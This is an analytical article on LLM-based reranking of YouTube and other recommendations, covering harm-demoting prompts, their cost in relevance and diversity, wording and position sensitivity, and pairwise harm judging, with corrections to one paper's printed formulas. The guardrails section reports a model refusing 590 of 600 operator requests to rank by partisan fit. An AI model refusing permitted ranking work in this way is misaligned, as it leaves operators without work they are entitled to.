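The rise under the personalization prompt is not unique to LLMs. Ranking by embedding similarity involves no instructions or judgments about content, yet it raised problematic videos further than any of the LLM rankings did. A new stolen-election video shares vocabulary with the ones a person has already watched, so its embedding is close to the average of their watch history.

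Embedding similarity also scored best on both relevance measures. The semantic measure favors it because that measure defines relevance by embeddings, but it also led on the topic measure. Based on these results, an operator who only wants recommendations that resemble the watch history would have no reason to pay for an LLM. The LLM's advantage is that it accepts instructions. An operator could instead keep the embedding ranking and subtract a penalty for harm, but Ghasemian and colleagues did not test that combination.

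In most rows without the instruction, relevance and problematic content rise together. YouTube is lowest on both, followed by GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3.8 and embedding similarity. But recommendations can match a person's interests more closely without including more conspiratorial videos. With the personalization prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's semantic AUC was 0.12 higher than YouTube's, while its problematic AUC was almost the same, perhaps because of guardrails that OpenAI trained into it.

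### What the instruction cost in relevance

Relevance was harder to measure than harm because Nielsen's data don't record clicks on recommendations. The eleventh video is what each person watched next, but it was among the 30 candidates in only 106 of the 9,848 sessions. For the rest, the researchers used a semantic proxy, the candidate whose embedding was closest to that of the eleventh video. Semantic AUC is the probability that the proxy ranks above another candidate chosen at random.

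The stand-in is fairly loose. In the right-leaning sessions, its average similarity to the video actually watched was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a random candidate from the same list, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

Topical AUC measures how often candidates on the dominant topic of a person's watch history rank above candidates on other topics, regardless of what the person watched next. An LLM assigned each video up to four topics from a list of 16, such as immigration or healthcare. The researchers then found each history's dominant topic, giving recent videos more weight, and left out sessions in which no topic reached 20 percent of the total weight.

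The constrained prompt scored 0.07 to 0.09 lower than the personalization prompt in semantic AUC and 0.03 to 0.06 lower in topical AUC. The first version of the study called the loss "modest", which is true on a scale from 0 to 1, but the personalization prompt had gained only 0.08 to 0.13 in semantic AUC over YouTube. The added instruction removed about two-thirds of that gain for the two newer models and nearly all of it for GPT-4o-mini. It also removed roughly half of the gain in topical relevance.

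How much an operator loses by adding the instruction depends on what the constrained prompt replaces. If an LLM reranker with a personalization prompt is already running, adding the instruction gives up most of the reranker's benefit. If the operator starts from YouTube's order, the constrained prompt appears to lose nothing. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 were still 0.04 and 0.05 ahead of YouTube in semantic AUC, GPT-4o-mini was level with it, and all three were slightly ahead on topics.

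The constrained prompt does not lower semantic AUC compared with YouTube's order, but this is weak evidence that it preserves recommendation quality. YouTube's semantic AUC is 0.50, which a random shuffle of the 30 videos would also score on average. Whether the constrained prompt makes the recommendations worse depends on what YouTube's order does well that the semantic proxy can't detect.

### Why YouTube scores at chance

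YouTube probably ranks its recommendations by things other than similarity to what the person will watch next, rather than listing them at random. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube names clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes as signals. It gives the example of a tennis fan who gets jazz videos because other people who like the same tennis videos enjoy jazz. If the fan's next video is about tennis, the jazz recommendation counts as a miss on the semantic proxy, even if the fan would have liked it.

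According to YouTube's help page, *How YouTube recommendations work*, the video now playing is the main signal for what to play next, which should favour similar videos. But all 30 candidates were already selected based on that signal, so it may have little further effect on their order.

Moderation could also lower YouTube's score. YouTube demotes what it calls borderline content, which includes conspiracy theories. It began doing this in 2019 and reports that US non-subscribers' watch time from recommendations of such content then fell by 70 percent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the top sidebar recommendation was, on average, more moderate than the rest of the sidebar. Someone with a very partisan viewing history will probably watch another partisan video next, so a ranking that puts a more moderate video first scores badly on a measure that rewards continuity.

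The study therefore compares the constrained prompt with a platform baseline that already demotes some of the same material, although an AUC of 0.48 for problematic videos shows very little demotion within the 30 candidates. YouTube may act mostly earlier, by keeping borderline videos out of the sidebar, or it may count different videos as problematic than the study's classifier does.

Ghasemian and colleagues tested this more directly using the 106 sessions in which the video the person watched next was among the candidates. They scored the same rankings against both that video and the most similar other candidate. YouTube scored 0.70 for the watched video and 0.51 for the similar one, while embedding similarity scored 0.76 for both. Content doesn't seem to explain why YouTube ranked the watched video higher, because the two videos have much the same content. Popularity, freshness or predicted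 engagement could explain the difference. So could YouTube's own influence, since people may have watched the video because YouTube had put it near the top of their list. The sessions come from only 18 people, and the researchers treat the contrast between YouTube and embedding similarity as suggestive.

These sessions also raise doubt about how much relevance the instruction sacrifices. Scored against the video the person watched, the personalization prompt reached 0.72 and the constrained prompt 0.59, apparently with GPT-4o-mini. Taken at face value, the constrained prompt was clearly less relevant than YouTube's order, and its loss compared with the personalization prompt (0.13) was larger than the semantic proxy gives for the same sessions (0.08). The confidence intervals are wide, at 0.48 to 0.64 for the constrained prompt and 0.52 to 0.78 for YouTube. The test also favours YouTube,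 which helped produce the choices used for scoring. But this is the study's only comparison between the constrained prompt and a choice that someone actually made, and it suggests that the instruction does reduce relevance.

The researchers tried eight ways of choosing the target video to see how much the relevance results depend on that choice. The first version of the study used OpenAI embeddings both to choose the target and to run the embedding ranking, which scored 0.75 over all sessions. When an independent embedding model chose the target, the score fell to 0.69, so part of the earlier lead came from the shared embeddings. As a control, the researchers chose targets by video length or by a scrambled version of the video's identifier. The differences between the ranking methods almost disappeared, as expected when the target is unrelated to content.

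Other versions chose a candidate from the same channel, or one with overlapping topic labels, and broke ties at random. The methods stayed in the same order, with embedding similarity first, then the personalization prompt, the constrained prompt and YouTube. But the gaps were only a quarter to a half as large as when embeddings broke the ties, and four of the nine comparisons between the constrained prompt and YouTube were no longer significant. There is solid evidence that personalization beats YouTube on content similarity, but not for the constrained prompt's small lead over YouTube.

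Delays between videos had little effect on the results. They could have mattered because a person may return to YouTube days later with other interests, which would make the old list of candidates a poor predictor of the next choice. In the right-leaning sessions, the median gap before the next video was 7 minutes. When the researchers kept only gaps of up to one minute, semantic AUC changed by at most 0.035 and the other measures hardly at all.

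Real clicks would be a better measure than any proxy, and the first version of the study included a test on a Microsoft dataset of the news articles people clicked on. GPT-4o-mini with the personalization prompt scored 0.58 for right-leaning readers, compared with 0.50 for a random order. The researchers report no result for the constrained prompt on this dataset, so we still don't know how many real clicks the instruction would lose.

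### Less one-sided, but not more diverse than YouTube

To measure viewpoint diversity, the researchers sorted videos into political categories from very left to very right and calculated the entropy of the top ten:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

$p_c$ is the share of the ten videos in category $c$. If all ten are in one category, $H$ is 0. If they are split evenly between two categories, $H$ is 1 bit, and if they are split evenly among five, it is 2.32 bits.

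The personalization prompt lowered diversity from YouTube's 1.51 bits to between 1.31 and 1.35. The constrained prompt raised it to 1.56 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.55 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.43 for Qwen3.8, none of which differs significantly from YouTube's figure. The constrained prompt's request for diverse viewpoints therefore reversed most or all of the narrowing caused by the LLM reranker, but there is no evidence that it gave viewers a wider range than they would have had without the reranker.

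The instruction did change which political side ranked higher. The AUC here measures how often videos that share the viewer's political side rank above the others. It was 0.50 for YouTube and rose to between 0.59 and 0.71 with the personalization prompt. With the constrained prompt it fell to 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 and 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so these right-leaning viewers' own side ranked slightly below the rest. Entropy can't show this shift because a top ten split six to four has an entropy of 0.97 bits whichever side has the six videos.

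It isn't clear why diversity stopped at about YouTube's level. The models may have only partly followed the request, or the 30 candidates may not have been varied enough for a much broader top ten. The study doesn't report the highest diversity possible from each list of candidates.

### Which of the added sentences did the work

The diversity clauses alone could push down problematic videos, because most of those videos lean right (see the previous section). The results give some idea of how serious this problem is for each model.

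With the constrained prompt, GPT-4o-mini has an AUC of 0.43 for problematic videos and 0.46 for right-leaning videos in general, the viewer's own side. Problematic videos fell barely further than right-leaning ones overall, which is roughly what would happen if the model had followed the diversity clauses and ignored the harm clauses. The figures are 0.24 and 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.29 and 0.46 for Qwen3.8. Those two models ranked problematic videos much lower than other right-leaning ones, so the harm clauses probably account for much of the drop.

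Even this isn't conclusive, because problematic videos are often at the far end of the political scale, where a request for balance might have its strongest effect. The influence could also run the other way, since a model that demotes conspiratorial videos lowers the average rank of right-leaning videos even if it doesn't rank videos by their politics.

*LLM-Enhanced Reranking for Complementary Product Recommendation* (2025) describes a reranker with one LLM component for diversity and another for accuracy. The researchers tested the diversity component alone and then both together. Alone, it improved diversity and accuracy near the top of the list, and the gain in diversity shrank on longer lists but stayed positive. With the accuracy component added, diversity on longer lists could fall below that of the original recommender. If the researchers had tested only the combination, they couldn't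 have told that the diversity component was working and that the accuracy component was cancelling its effect.

It is also unclear which part of the instruction made the YouTube recommendations less relevant. It may have been mostly the diversity clauses, under which the model is supposed to move videos up because they differ from what the viewer usually watches. An operator who cares only about conspiratorial and extremist material might then get most of the benefit, with a smaller loss of relevance, by leaving those clauses out. But for GPT-4o-mini, leaving them out might also remove most of the benefit.

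### Is the measured cost an upper bound?

Ghasemian and colleagues describe the measured loss of relevance as an upper bound because they did not tune the wording of the prompt. A better instruction should be able to demote problematic videos just as much while losing less relevance.

*FRESCO* (2026), which optimizes instructions for LLM rerankers in document search, calls an instruction Pareto-optimal if no other instruction improves one objective without making another worse. Its two objectives are good rankings for questions whose answers change over time and good rankings for questions whose answers don't. These can conflict, because an instruction that stresses recent documents helps with the first kind of question and can hurt with the second. Its method searches for a set of Pareto-optimal instructions, from which an operator can pick a preferred balance. The constrained prompt would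 be Pareto-optimal only by luck, since nobody searched for alternatives. If it isn't, some other wording achieves the same demotion with less loss on other objectives, or more demotion with the same loss.

The measured loss of relevance is therefore a sound upper bound on the loss from the best possible prompt for these three models, on these sessions and by these measures, because the best prompt would do at least as well as the constrained prompt. It doesn't limit the loss from a different operator's prompt. An untuned instruction for another site could easily do worse, and in Carraro and Bridge's experiments with anime and books, the strength of the wording was a poor predictor of the loss of relevance.

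The bound also applies only to the amount of demotion the researchers observed. A stricter instruction that moved every problematic video to the end of the list might reduce recommendation quality more, especially for viewers who have watched mostly such videos, because the remaining problematic candidates may also be the most relevant to them. The study has no data on demotion that strong, since its lowest problematic AUC is 0.24.

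Finally, the bound depends on the semantic proxy. Judging by the 106 sessions with a real next video, the proxy understates the loss. Tuning the prompt against the proxy could worsen the problem by favoring wordings that score well on it but poorly with viewers. An operator with real clicks or satisfaction surveys could measure the loss directly by showing some users the constrained ranking and others the ordinary one.

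## Why the same instruction works differently across models and inputs

In the YouTube experiment, the same constrained prompt pushed problematic videos much further down the list with GPT-5.6 Sol (AUC 0.24) than with GPT-4o-mini (0.43). Besides the instruction, the ranking depends on the viewer's history, the other candidates, the model's training and small details of the prompt, and an operator can't predict their effect by reading the instruction.

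### When topic and politics point to different videos

In real viewing data, videos on a viewer's usual topic tend to come from the viewer's political side too, so it is hard to tell whether a model has matched topic or politics. Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two with artificial sessions in which each watch history covered one topic (abortion, immigration or elections) from one political extreme. Of the 30 candidate videos, those on that topic came from the opposite extreme, while those on the other two topics came from the viewer's own side. The summaries covered only the part of each video about its assigned topic. The models received the personalization prompt, which doesn't mention politics.

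In each cell below, the first number is the AUC for videos on the history's topic and the second is the AUC for videos from the viewer's side.

| Ranking method | Abortion, very left | Abortion, very right | Immigration, very left | Immigration, very right | Elections, very left | Elections, very right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding similarity | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.98 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.40 |
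| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 / 0.35 | 0.91 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.39 / 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.00 / 0.35 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.99 / 0.27 | 0.96 / 0.32 | 0.63 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.59 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.93 / 0.38 | 0.96 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.28 | 0.77 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.33 / 0.66 |

On abortion and immigration, every method put topic first, even though this meant recommending the other side's videos. On elections, the embedding ranking still put topic first, but GPT-4o-mini favored the viewer's side for both left-wing and right-wing histories. The two newer models, Qwen3.8 and Sol, clearly favored the viewer's side only for right-wing histories. For left-wing histories, Qwen3.8 was close to even and Sol still leaned toward topic. The study's summary that partisan alignment outweighs topic on elections therefore holds clearly in four of the six combinations of model and political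 side.

In many cells, the two AUCs add up to more than 1. They would add up to exactly 1 if every candidate fitted the design, so the labels used to compute them can't match the design's categories perfectly. The contrast between elections and the other topics is still large.

The researchers suggest that topic is a weaker cue for elections because election videos also deal with the economy, abortion and immigration. Their embedding measurements don't support this. For both elections and immigration, same-topic videos from the opposite side had an average similarity of 0.54 to the watch history, against 0.35 for other-topic videos from the viewer's side. If topic is a weaker cue for elections, the reason is something that affects LLMs but not embeddings. Whatever the cause, an operator who tests a prompt on immigration videos could conclude that it makes the model rank by topic, then find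 that the model ranks by politics during an election campaign.

In a second experiment, each history covered one topic from a single political position, from very left to very right, and the candidates covered the whole political range on the same topic. All the rerankers, including the embedding one, ranked candidates on the history's side higher. For very-right histories, the LLMs' AUC for very-right candidates was 0.52 to 0.78 on abortion, 0.80 to 0.89 on immigration and 0.76 to 0.84 on elections, while their AUC for very-left candidates was 0.25 to 0.49. For very-left histories, the pattern was roughly reversed, with 0.63 to 0.84 for very-left candidates and 0.22 to 0.45 for very-right ones.

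Some models ranked content more strongly by politics than others did. For histories of very right-wing abortion content, the average political score of Qwen3.8's recommendations fell from about 70 in first place to about 30 in 20th, on the study's 0-to-100 scale. GPT-4o-mini's average fell only from 58 to 46.

The results for moderately right-wing histories matter most for extreme content. With these histories, very-right candidates scored higher than moderately right-wing ones on immigration (0.63 to 0.79 versus 0.56 to 0.71) and elections (0.64 to 0.75 versus 0.55 to 0.63), even though the moderate candidates matched the histories better. On abortion, the moderate candidates scored higher. So on two of the three topics, a request for personalization alone moved the list toward the extreme. But a very partisan video isn't necessarily conspiratorial or extremist. Neither experiment counted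 problematic videos or used the constrained prompt, so we don't know how well the harm clauses counteract this shift on each topic.

### Guardrails and refusals

Given the same personalization prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 ranked problematic videos higher than YouTube did, but Sol did not. Ghasemian and colleagues suspect that a guardrail in Sol explains the difference, because Sol declined 590 of 600 requests when a variant of the prompt told it to rank by partisan fit as well as topic.

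This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture, because the refusals came from a different prompt and we can't tell from the rankings Sol does return whether a trained restriction influenced them.

In the real right-leaning sessions, however, Sol with the personalization prompt favored the viewer's political side more than GPT-4o-mini did (AUC 0.64 against 0.59). Whatever makes Sol decline to rank by politics on request doesn't stop it from doing something similar when the prompt doesn't mention politics. If a guardrail kept problematic videos from rising in the rankings, it would have to act specifically on conspiratorial or extremist material, and the refusals aren't direct evidence of such a guardrail.

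Neither the developer nor the model's generation is enough to explain the difference, since Sol and GPT-4o-mini come from the same developer, and Sol and Qwen3.8 are both current models. A more direct test would be to run one open-weight model on the same lists before and after safety training.

Refusals are a practical problem in reranking because the operator's software still has to show the videos in some order, whereas a chatbot user can rephrase the request. Research systems use simple fallbacks. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a study of reranking for relevance and diversity, repeats the request once after an invalid answer and keeps the original order if the retry fails. Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, tried up to five times before using a random order.

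Neither fallback reduces exposure to harmful content. Suppose a constrained prompt gives a top-five exposure of 0.10 and the platform's order gives 0.20, as for Sol and YouTube. If the model refused one list in five and those lists were typical, falling back to the platform's order would raise average exposure to 0.12. But a guardrail would probably trigger most often on the lists with the most extreme material. If the platform's order gave those lists an exposure of 0.50, and the others stayed at 0.10, the average would be 0.18. An operator could instead send refused lists to a second model.

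Sol's answers seldom lacked a video the researchers needed, which suggests that it rarely refuses under the ordinary prompts. But that check covered only 106 sessions, and a developer's update can change a model's guardrails even when the operator's prompt stays the same.

### Small changes in wording

Researchers studying harmful content have compared models and watch histories, as in the YouTube experiment, and Oak and colleagues compared naming the harm, defining it and giving examples of it. The evidence on language, minor rewording, candidate order, list length and the number of instructions comes from work on films, books, products, search and general writing tasks, so it applies to harmful content only by analogy.

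Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, gave three models 25 films or songs from a person's history and asked for 30 new ones. They reworded the request without changing its meaning, for example from "recommend movies" to "choose movies". On a scale where 0 means identical lists, the top 20 changed by 0.45 to 0.61 on average. Adding a sentence about the person's age or gender increased the change by 0.03 to 0.08. They did not rerun the original prompt, so some of the change may be random.

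Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked OpenAI and Anthropic models for product recommendations, using both repeated and reworded prompts. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both divided by the number on either. Lists from two runs of the same prompt had an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, but lists from two prompts with cosmetic differences, such as "best" and "top", had an overlap of only 0.288. The models also searched the web, so a new wording could bring up different pages. The researchers work for a company and use the result to criticize commercial brand-tracking tools, so an independent replication would be useful.

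In both studies, the model could recommend any item. A reranker with a fixed candidate set can change only the order, so these numbers don't predict how far an instruction would move a video in the ranking. Still, given these numbers, an operator should probably compare a reworded instruction with a rerun of the old one before crediting the new wording with an improvement.

Wording also matters when the candidates are fixed. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) varied a few words in the role assigned to Llama 3.1 8B for ranking search results. With roles meant to make the ranking worse, quality ranged from 0.094 to 0.555, where 1 is perfect. Roles meant to help gave more consistent results. Like the roles meant to worsen the ranking, a harm clause works against the usual task of putting the best match first, so its wording may matter more than that of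 the relevance clauses, but this is untested.

The best wording depends on the model. Kusano and colleagues compared 23 types of prompt on 12 models, using lists of ten candidates. Cheaper models did better when the prompt told them to first restate the task or consider background knowledge. For stronger models, a simple prompt often worked as well or better. Ghasemian and colleagues used the same constrained prompt on all three models without tuning it, so part of the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Sol could come from how well the wording suits each model.

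The candidate list also limits how much an instruction's wording can improve the ranking. In *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026), the best film prompt scored 52 percent higher than a basic one when the candidate list was idealized, but the advantage disappeared when the candidates came from a realistic first stage. Similarly, if nearly every video in a list were harmful, or none were, even a perfect instruction could change little by reordering them.

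### The order and number of candidates

A reranker's candidates form a set, so the order in which the program lists them shouldn't matter. Bito, Ren and He found in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) that it can influence the result disproportionately. To measure how inconsistent the rankings are, they gave three small models the same films or books in 20 shuffled orders in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026). They read out the rankings without randomness, so any difference came from the shuffling.

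For lists of 25, the average agreement between two rankings was between 0.58 and 0.70 on Kendall's $\tau$. This measure is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so

$$\text{share of reversed pairs} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

A list of 25 has 300 pairs. Shuffling the input therefore reversed 45 to 63 of them, or 15 to 21 percent.

The direction of position bias varies by model. With Llama 3.2 3B, films listed early in the prompt were less likely to reach the top five than films listed late, whether the list had 15, 25 or 50 films. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 ranked the correct product higher when it came first in the prompt than when it came 10th or 20th. An operator can't solve the problem by always listing suspect videos last, because some models might then rank them higher.

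Position bias probably has little effect on the YouTube averages. YouTube's own order spread problematic videos almost evenly through the list, so even if the prompt kept that order, a preference for early or late positions would raise about as many problematic videos as it lowered. The bias could still affect individual viewers, because the same conspiratorial video might reach the top five from one position in the prompt but not from another. No one has shown whether a harm clause becomes less effective as the list gets longer.

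Bito and colleagues also compared remedies. Combining three shuffled runs raised agreement to between 0.72 and 0.80. Having the model pick one item at a time, reshuffling after each pick, raised it to between 0.76 and 0.83 but took 25 calls per list. Another method put a relevant item in the top five more often than the others did, but its agreement was below 0.13. An operator who checks only accuracy would miss this instability. A better check is to shuffle each list several times and count how often each problematic video reaches the top.

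### More instructions, other languages

Models also differ in how many instructions they can follow at once. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), three models from different providers followed about 96 percent of instructions when given only one. With 20 at once, the share fell to 60 percent for Claude Sonnet, 43 percent for Gemini and 20 percent for GPT-5-mini. Vasileva found a similar spread among 15 models in the chance of meeting every constraint at once. For 12 of them, that chance fell below half at three constraints or fewer, well before it did for the strongest model.

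The failures in these tests were silent, which is a particular problem for a harm rule. The operator finds out when a reranker ignores the format rule, because the program can't read the answer, but a reranker that ignores the harm rule still returns a valid list of 30 videos.

A rule's position in the prompt may also affect how well a model follows it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral followed constraints better when they came later in the prompt, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek did not. The constrained prompt mentions harm near both the beginning and the end, which is a reasonable precaution when an operator may switch models.

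There is less evidence on language, and it is older. Ozsov (2024), in *Multilingual Prompts in LLM-Based Recommenders*, translated the prompts for a recommender based on T5, an early language model, that had been fine-tuned with English prompts. In the worst case, which was film recommendation, accuracy fell by about 20 percent in Spanish and 85 percent in Turkish. In other settings it barely changed or even rose. Further training with prompts in all three languages made the results more even across languages but slightly worse in English. Current models handle many more languages, so these figures are weak evidence of how they perform today. But the YouTube experiment relied on English captions, and an operator can't assume that a model will recognize a conspiracy theory as well in Turkish as in English, or that a translated harm clause will be as effective as the original.

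### When an instruction overcorrects

An instruction can also have too much effect. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) measured this in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, using instructions to be fair. They gave three small models the histories of 300 news readers and 300 job seekers and asked for five titles per person. Some prompts replaced "this user" with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role such as "a senior citizen". The researchers compared the resulting lists with those for "this user" and counted a model as fairer if the similarity was about the same for every group.

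In the best case, telling Llama 3.1 8B to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group cut the variation between age groups in job recommendations by 74 percent, from 0.208 to 0.054. Relevance was comparable across the prompts, with some exceptions.

The same instruction to avoid gender bias had opposite effects on two models. In job recommendations, it reduced the largest difference between gender groups from 0.077 to 0.027 with Llama, but increased it from 0.061 to 0.180 with Gemma 2. A small difference on this measure doesn't necessarily mean that groups are treated fairly. In news recommendations, the differences between age groups were close to zero because mentioning age changed almost the entire list for every group.

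In news recommendations, the models overcorrected when the prompt contained "her" and an instruction to avoid gender bias. They recommended disproportionately many articles about women, such as women's achievements and women's sports. The lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. The general instruction, which didn't name gender, gave the most neutral results. Naming gender may have made the models focus on it more.

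A harm instruction could similarly overcorrect by lowering the rank of every video that mentions a conspiracy theory, including the journalist's debunking video in the earlier example. The problematic AUC is a poor test for this because it can fall sharply even if a few useful videos drop along with the harmful ones. An operator would need to check separately that harmless videos on the same subjects keep their rank. Ghasemian and colleagues report no such check.

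## Judging harm separately from relevance

An operator can ask the model to judge only harm and have a program combine those judgments with an existing ranking. The model then has no watch history to match, and the operator can read, count and correct its judgments before they affect anyone's list. The constrained prompt, by contrast, returns only a ranking.

### Comparing videos two at a time

Oak and colleagues built such a system for lists of 20 YouTube videos. It works like this:

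1. Every video starts with 0 points.
2. A program gives the model the texts of two videos and asks which is more harmful. The model can pick either one or answer "NONE".
3. A video gets a point each time the model picks it. After "NONE", neither video gets one.
4. The program repeats this for every pair, in both orders, so that a tendency to pick the first text evens out.
5. It sorts the list, with the fewest points at the top.

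Suppose the list contains four of the earlier videos: the county audit, the bread recipe, the conservative host with the disputed fraud figure, and the secret group that fixed the count. That makes 12 comparisons. If the model picks the secret-group video as more harmful every time it appears, that video gets 6 points. If the model also picks the host's video over the audit and the bread recipe, the host's video gets 4. If it answers "NONE" when comparing the audit with the bread recipe, both stay at 0.

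The "NONE" answer is the main change from an earlier method for ranking search results, which gives half a point for a tie. Half points would give harmless videos harm scores just from being compared with each other. With "NONE", they all stay at 0 if the model makes no mistakes. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to handle ties, but if the sorting program keeps tied videos in their original order, the harmless videos keep the platform's ranking and whatever relevance it had.

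Small errors can disturb that order. If the model picks the audit over the bread once, the audit has 1 point and falls below every harmless video that still has 0. A list with 14 harmless videos needs 182 comparisons among those videos alone, so an error rate of 2 percent would produce three or four mistaken points per list. The harmful videos would still be at the bottom, but the list would lose some of the relevance ranking above them.

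The method also requires many comparisons. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 380 comparisons. (If followed literally, the printed loop compares each pair twice as often, for a total of 760.) The 30 candidates in the YouTube experiment would need at least 870.

The operator also cannot reuse the points elsewhere. They depend on the rest of the list, so no fixed number of points marks a video as harmful. With a model that makes no mistakes, a harmful video gets at least 36 points in a list with 18 harmless videos, but in a list with ten harmless and ten harmful videos, the mildest harmful one gets only 20.

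### What the model was told about harm

Of the three versions of the question that Oak and colleagues compared, the simplest asks only which text is "more harmful".

Another version defines harm by six categories: information harms (such as conspiracy theories), hate and harassment, addictive content, clickbait, sexual content, and physical harms. This definition is broad. It lists game play under addictive harms and "how to" among the signs of a clickbait title, so a model applying it literally could mark down a video called "How to bake bread". An operator who copied this prompt to reduce extremism would also demote celebrity gossip.

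The third version shows the model examples of harmful texts before asking the question. To avoid a lopsided selection, the researchers turned the harmful videos in their dataset into embeddings, grouped similar ones together, and took the video nearest the center of each group, so each example stands for a different kind of harm. Unlike the other two versions, this one requires videos that people have already labelled. All the examples are harmful, so the model can't learn from them where the boundary between harmful and harmless content lies.

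### Three measures and how to check them

The researchers measured the reordered lists in three ways:

- Top-Pref-$k$ is the share of harmless videos among the first $k$.
- Per-Pref-$k$ is how far down the list a person gets before reaching the $k$-th harmful video, as a fraction of the list. If the first harmful video in a list of 20 is in fifth place, Per-Pref-1 is 0.25.
- Exponentially Weighted Normalization (EWN) compares the order with the best and worst possible orders of the same videos. The best order scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

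For EWN, each place has half the weight of the place above it. With $g_i = 1$ for a harmless video in place $i$ and 0 for a harmful one, the score is

$$\text{EWN} = \frac{S - S_{\text{worst}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{worst}}} \qquad \text{where} \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2^{-i} g_i$$

For example, a recommender might rank five videos in the order harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless. The five places have weights of 16/32, 8/32, 4/32, 2/32 and 1/32. The harmless videos are in places 1, 3 and 5, so $S$ is 21/32. $S$ would be 28/32 in the best order, with the harmless videos in the first three places, and 7/32 in the worst order, with them in the last three. EWN is therefore (21 − 7)/(28 − 7), or about 0.67.

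The formula printed in the paper gives a different answer. With $p$ harmless videos out of $n$, the worst-case term should be $2^{p-n} - 2^{-n}$, which follows from the derivation in the paper's appendix, but the printed formula subtracts $2^{-p} - 2^{-n}$. In the example, it subtracts 3/32 instead of 7/32, which raises the score to 18/21, or 0.86. The best possible order would score 25/21, or 1.19, although the maximum is supposed to be 1. The two formulas agree only when exactly half the videos are harmful.

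This is probably a misprint. In random lists with 10 percent harmful videos, EWN should average about 0.87 with the corrected formula and 1.20 with the printed one. The paper reports 0.874 for its unranked lists, so the researchers seem to have calculated the results correctly.

The Top-Pref figures have a more serious problem. The paper reports that 70.5 percent of the first five videos were harmless in the original lists with 10 percent harm, and 74.8 percent in those with 50 percent harm. The researchers drew the lists at random, so these figures should be near 90 and 50 percent. The top-ten figures are impossible under the stated definition. A list of 20 with 10 percent harm contains two harmful videos, so at least 80 percent of the first ten must be harmless, but the paper reports 48.5 percent for the original lists and 77 percent for its best method.

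The numbers make sense if they are the share of harmful videos that fall *outside* the top $k$. In a random list, 75 percent of the harmful videos should be outside the top five and 50 percent outside the top ten, however many there are. The original lists have about 73 and 49 percent at every harm level. If this reading is right, the prompt with examples raised the recalculated harmless share of the top five from 88 to 96 percent in lists with 10 percent harm, and from 50 to 72 percent in lists with 50 percent harm. The paper's figures for that prompt, 90.5 and 86.1 percent, would then make heavily harmful lists look much safer than they were.

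### Better than moderation tools, on some kinds of harm

The main tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100 lists at each harm level. For comparison, the researchers sorted the lists by scores from two existing moderation tools. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates how toxic a comment is. OpenAI's moderation tool gives separate scores for categories such as hate and violence, and the researchers used the highest score. Higher numbers are better in every column of the table.

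| Ranking | EWN, 10% harmful | EWN, 30% harmful | EWN, 50% harmful | Per-Pref-1, 30% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original random order | 0.874 | 0.710 | 0.487 | 0.143 |
| Perspective | 0.907 | 0.738 | 0.528 | 0.173 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.898 | 0.760 | 0.547 | 0.205 |
| GPT-3.5, no definition | 0.933 | 0.842 | 0.705 | 0.252 |
| GPT-3.5, definition | 0.953 | 0.850 | 0.737 | 0.269 |
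| GPT-3.5, examples | 0.944 | 0.864 | 0.720 | 0.268 |

GPT-3.5 beat both tools at every harm level, even without a definition of harm. But in lists where 30 percent of the videos were harmful, the first harmful video moved only from about third place to between fifth and sixth. A perfect ranking would have put it 15th.

Oak and colleagues conclude that the LLM's advantage grows as lists become more harmful, because the gain in EWN from the prompt with a definition rises from 0.079 at 10 percent harm to 0.250 at 50 percent. But a random order scores much lower on EWN when there is more harm, which leaves more room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gain falls from 63 to 49 percent. EWN also gives 97 percent of its weight to the first five places in a list of 20, so what appears further down barely affects the score.

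The comparison with the two tools is somewhat unfair, since neither was built to recognize clickbait or gambling promotion. On harms closer to their purpose, the LLM had little or no advantage. On a dataset of toxic comments, Perspective reached an EWN of 0.990 and GPT-3.5 between 0.939 and 0.982. Jigsaw released both that dataset and Perspective, so Perspective may have seen the test comments in training. On a dataset of hate speech, GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's tool both scored above 0.999. The LLM's main advantage is that an operator can describe a new kind of harm to it in a sentence. Using an LLM also avoids relying on one company to keep a special-purpose tool running. Perspective, for example, will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

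### Four examples, and a model that got worse

Using more than four examples did not clearly help. GPT-3.5 reached an EWN of 0.953 with four examples, between 0.910 and 0.914 with 8, 12 or 16, and 0.935 with 20. The researchers suspect that a model given many examples follows those particular cases too closely. Using four also keeps the prompt shorter, which matters when a program sends it 380 times per list.

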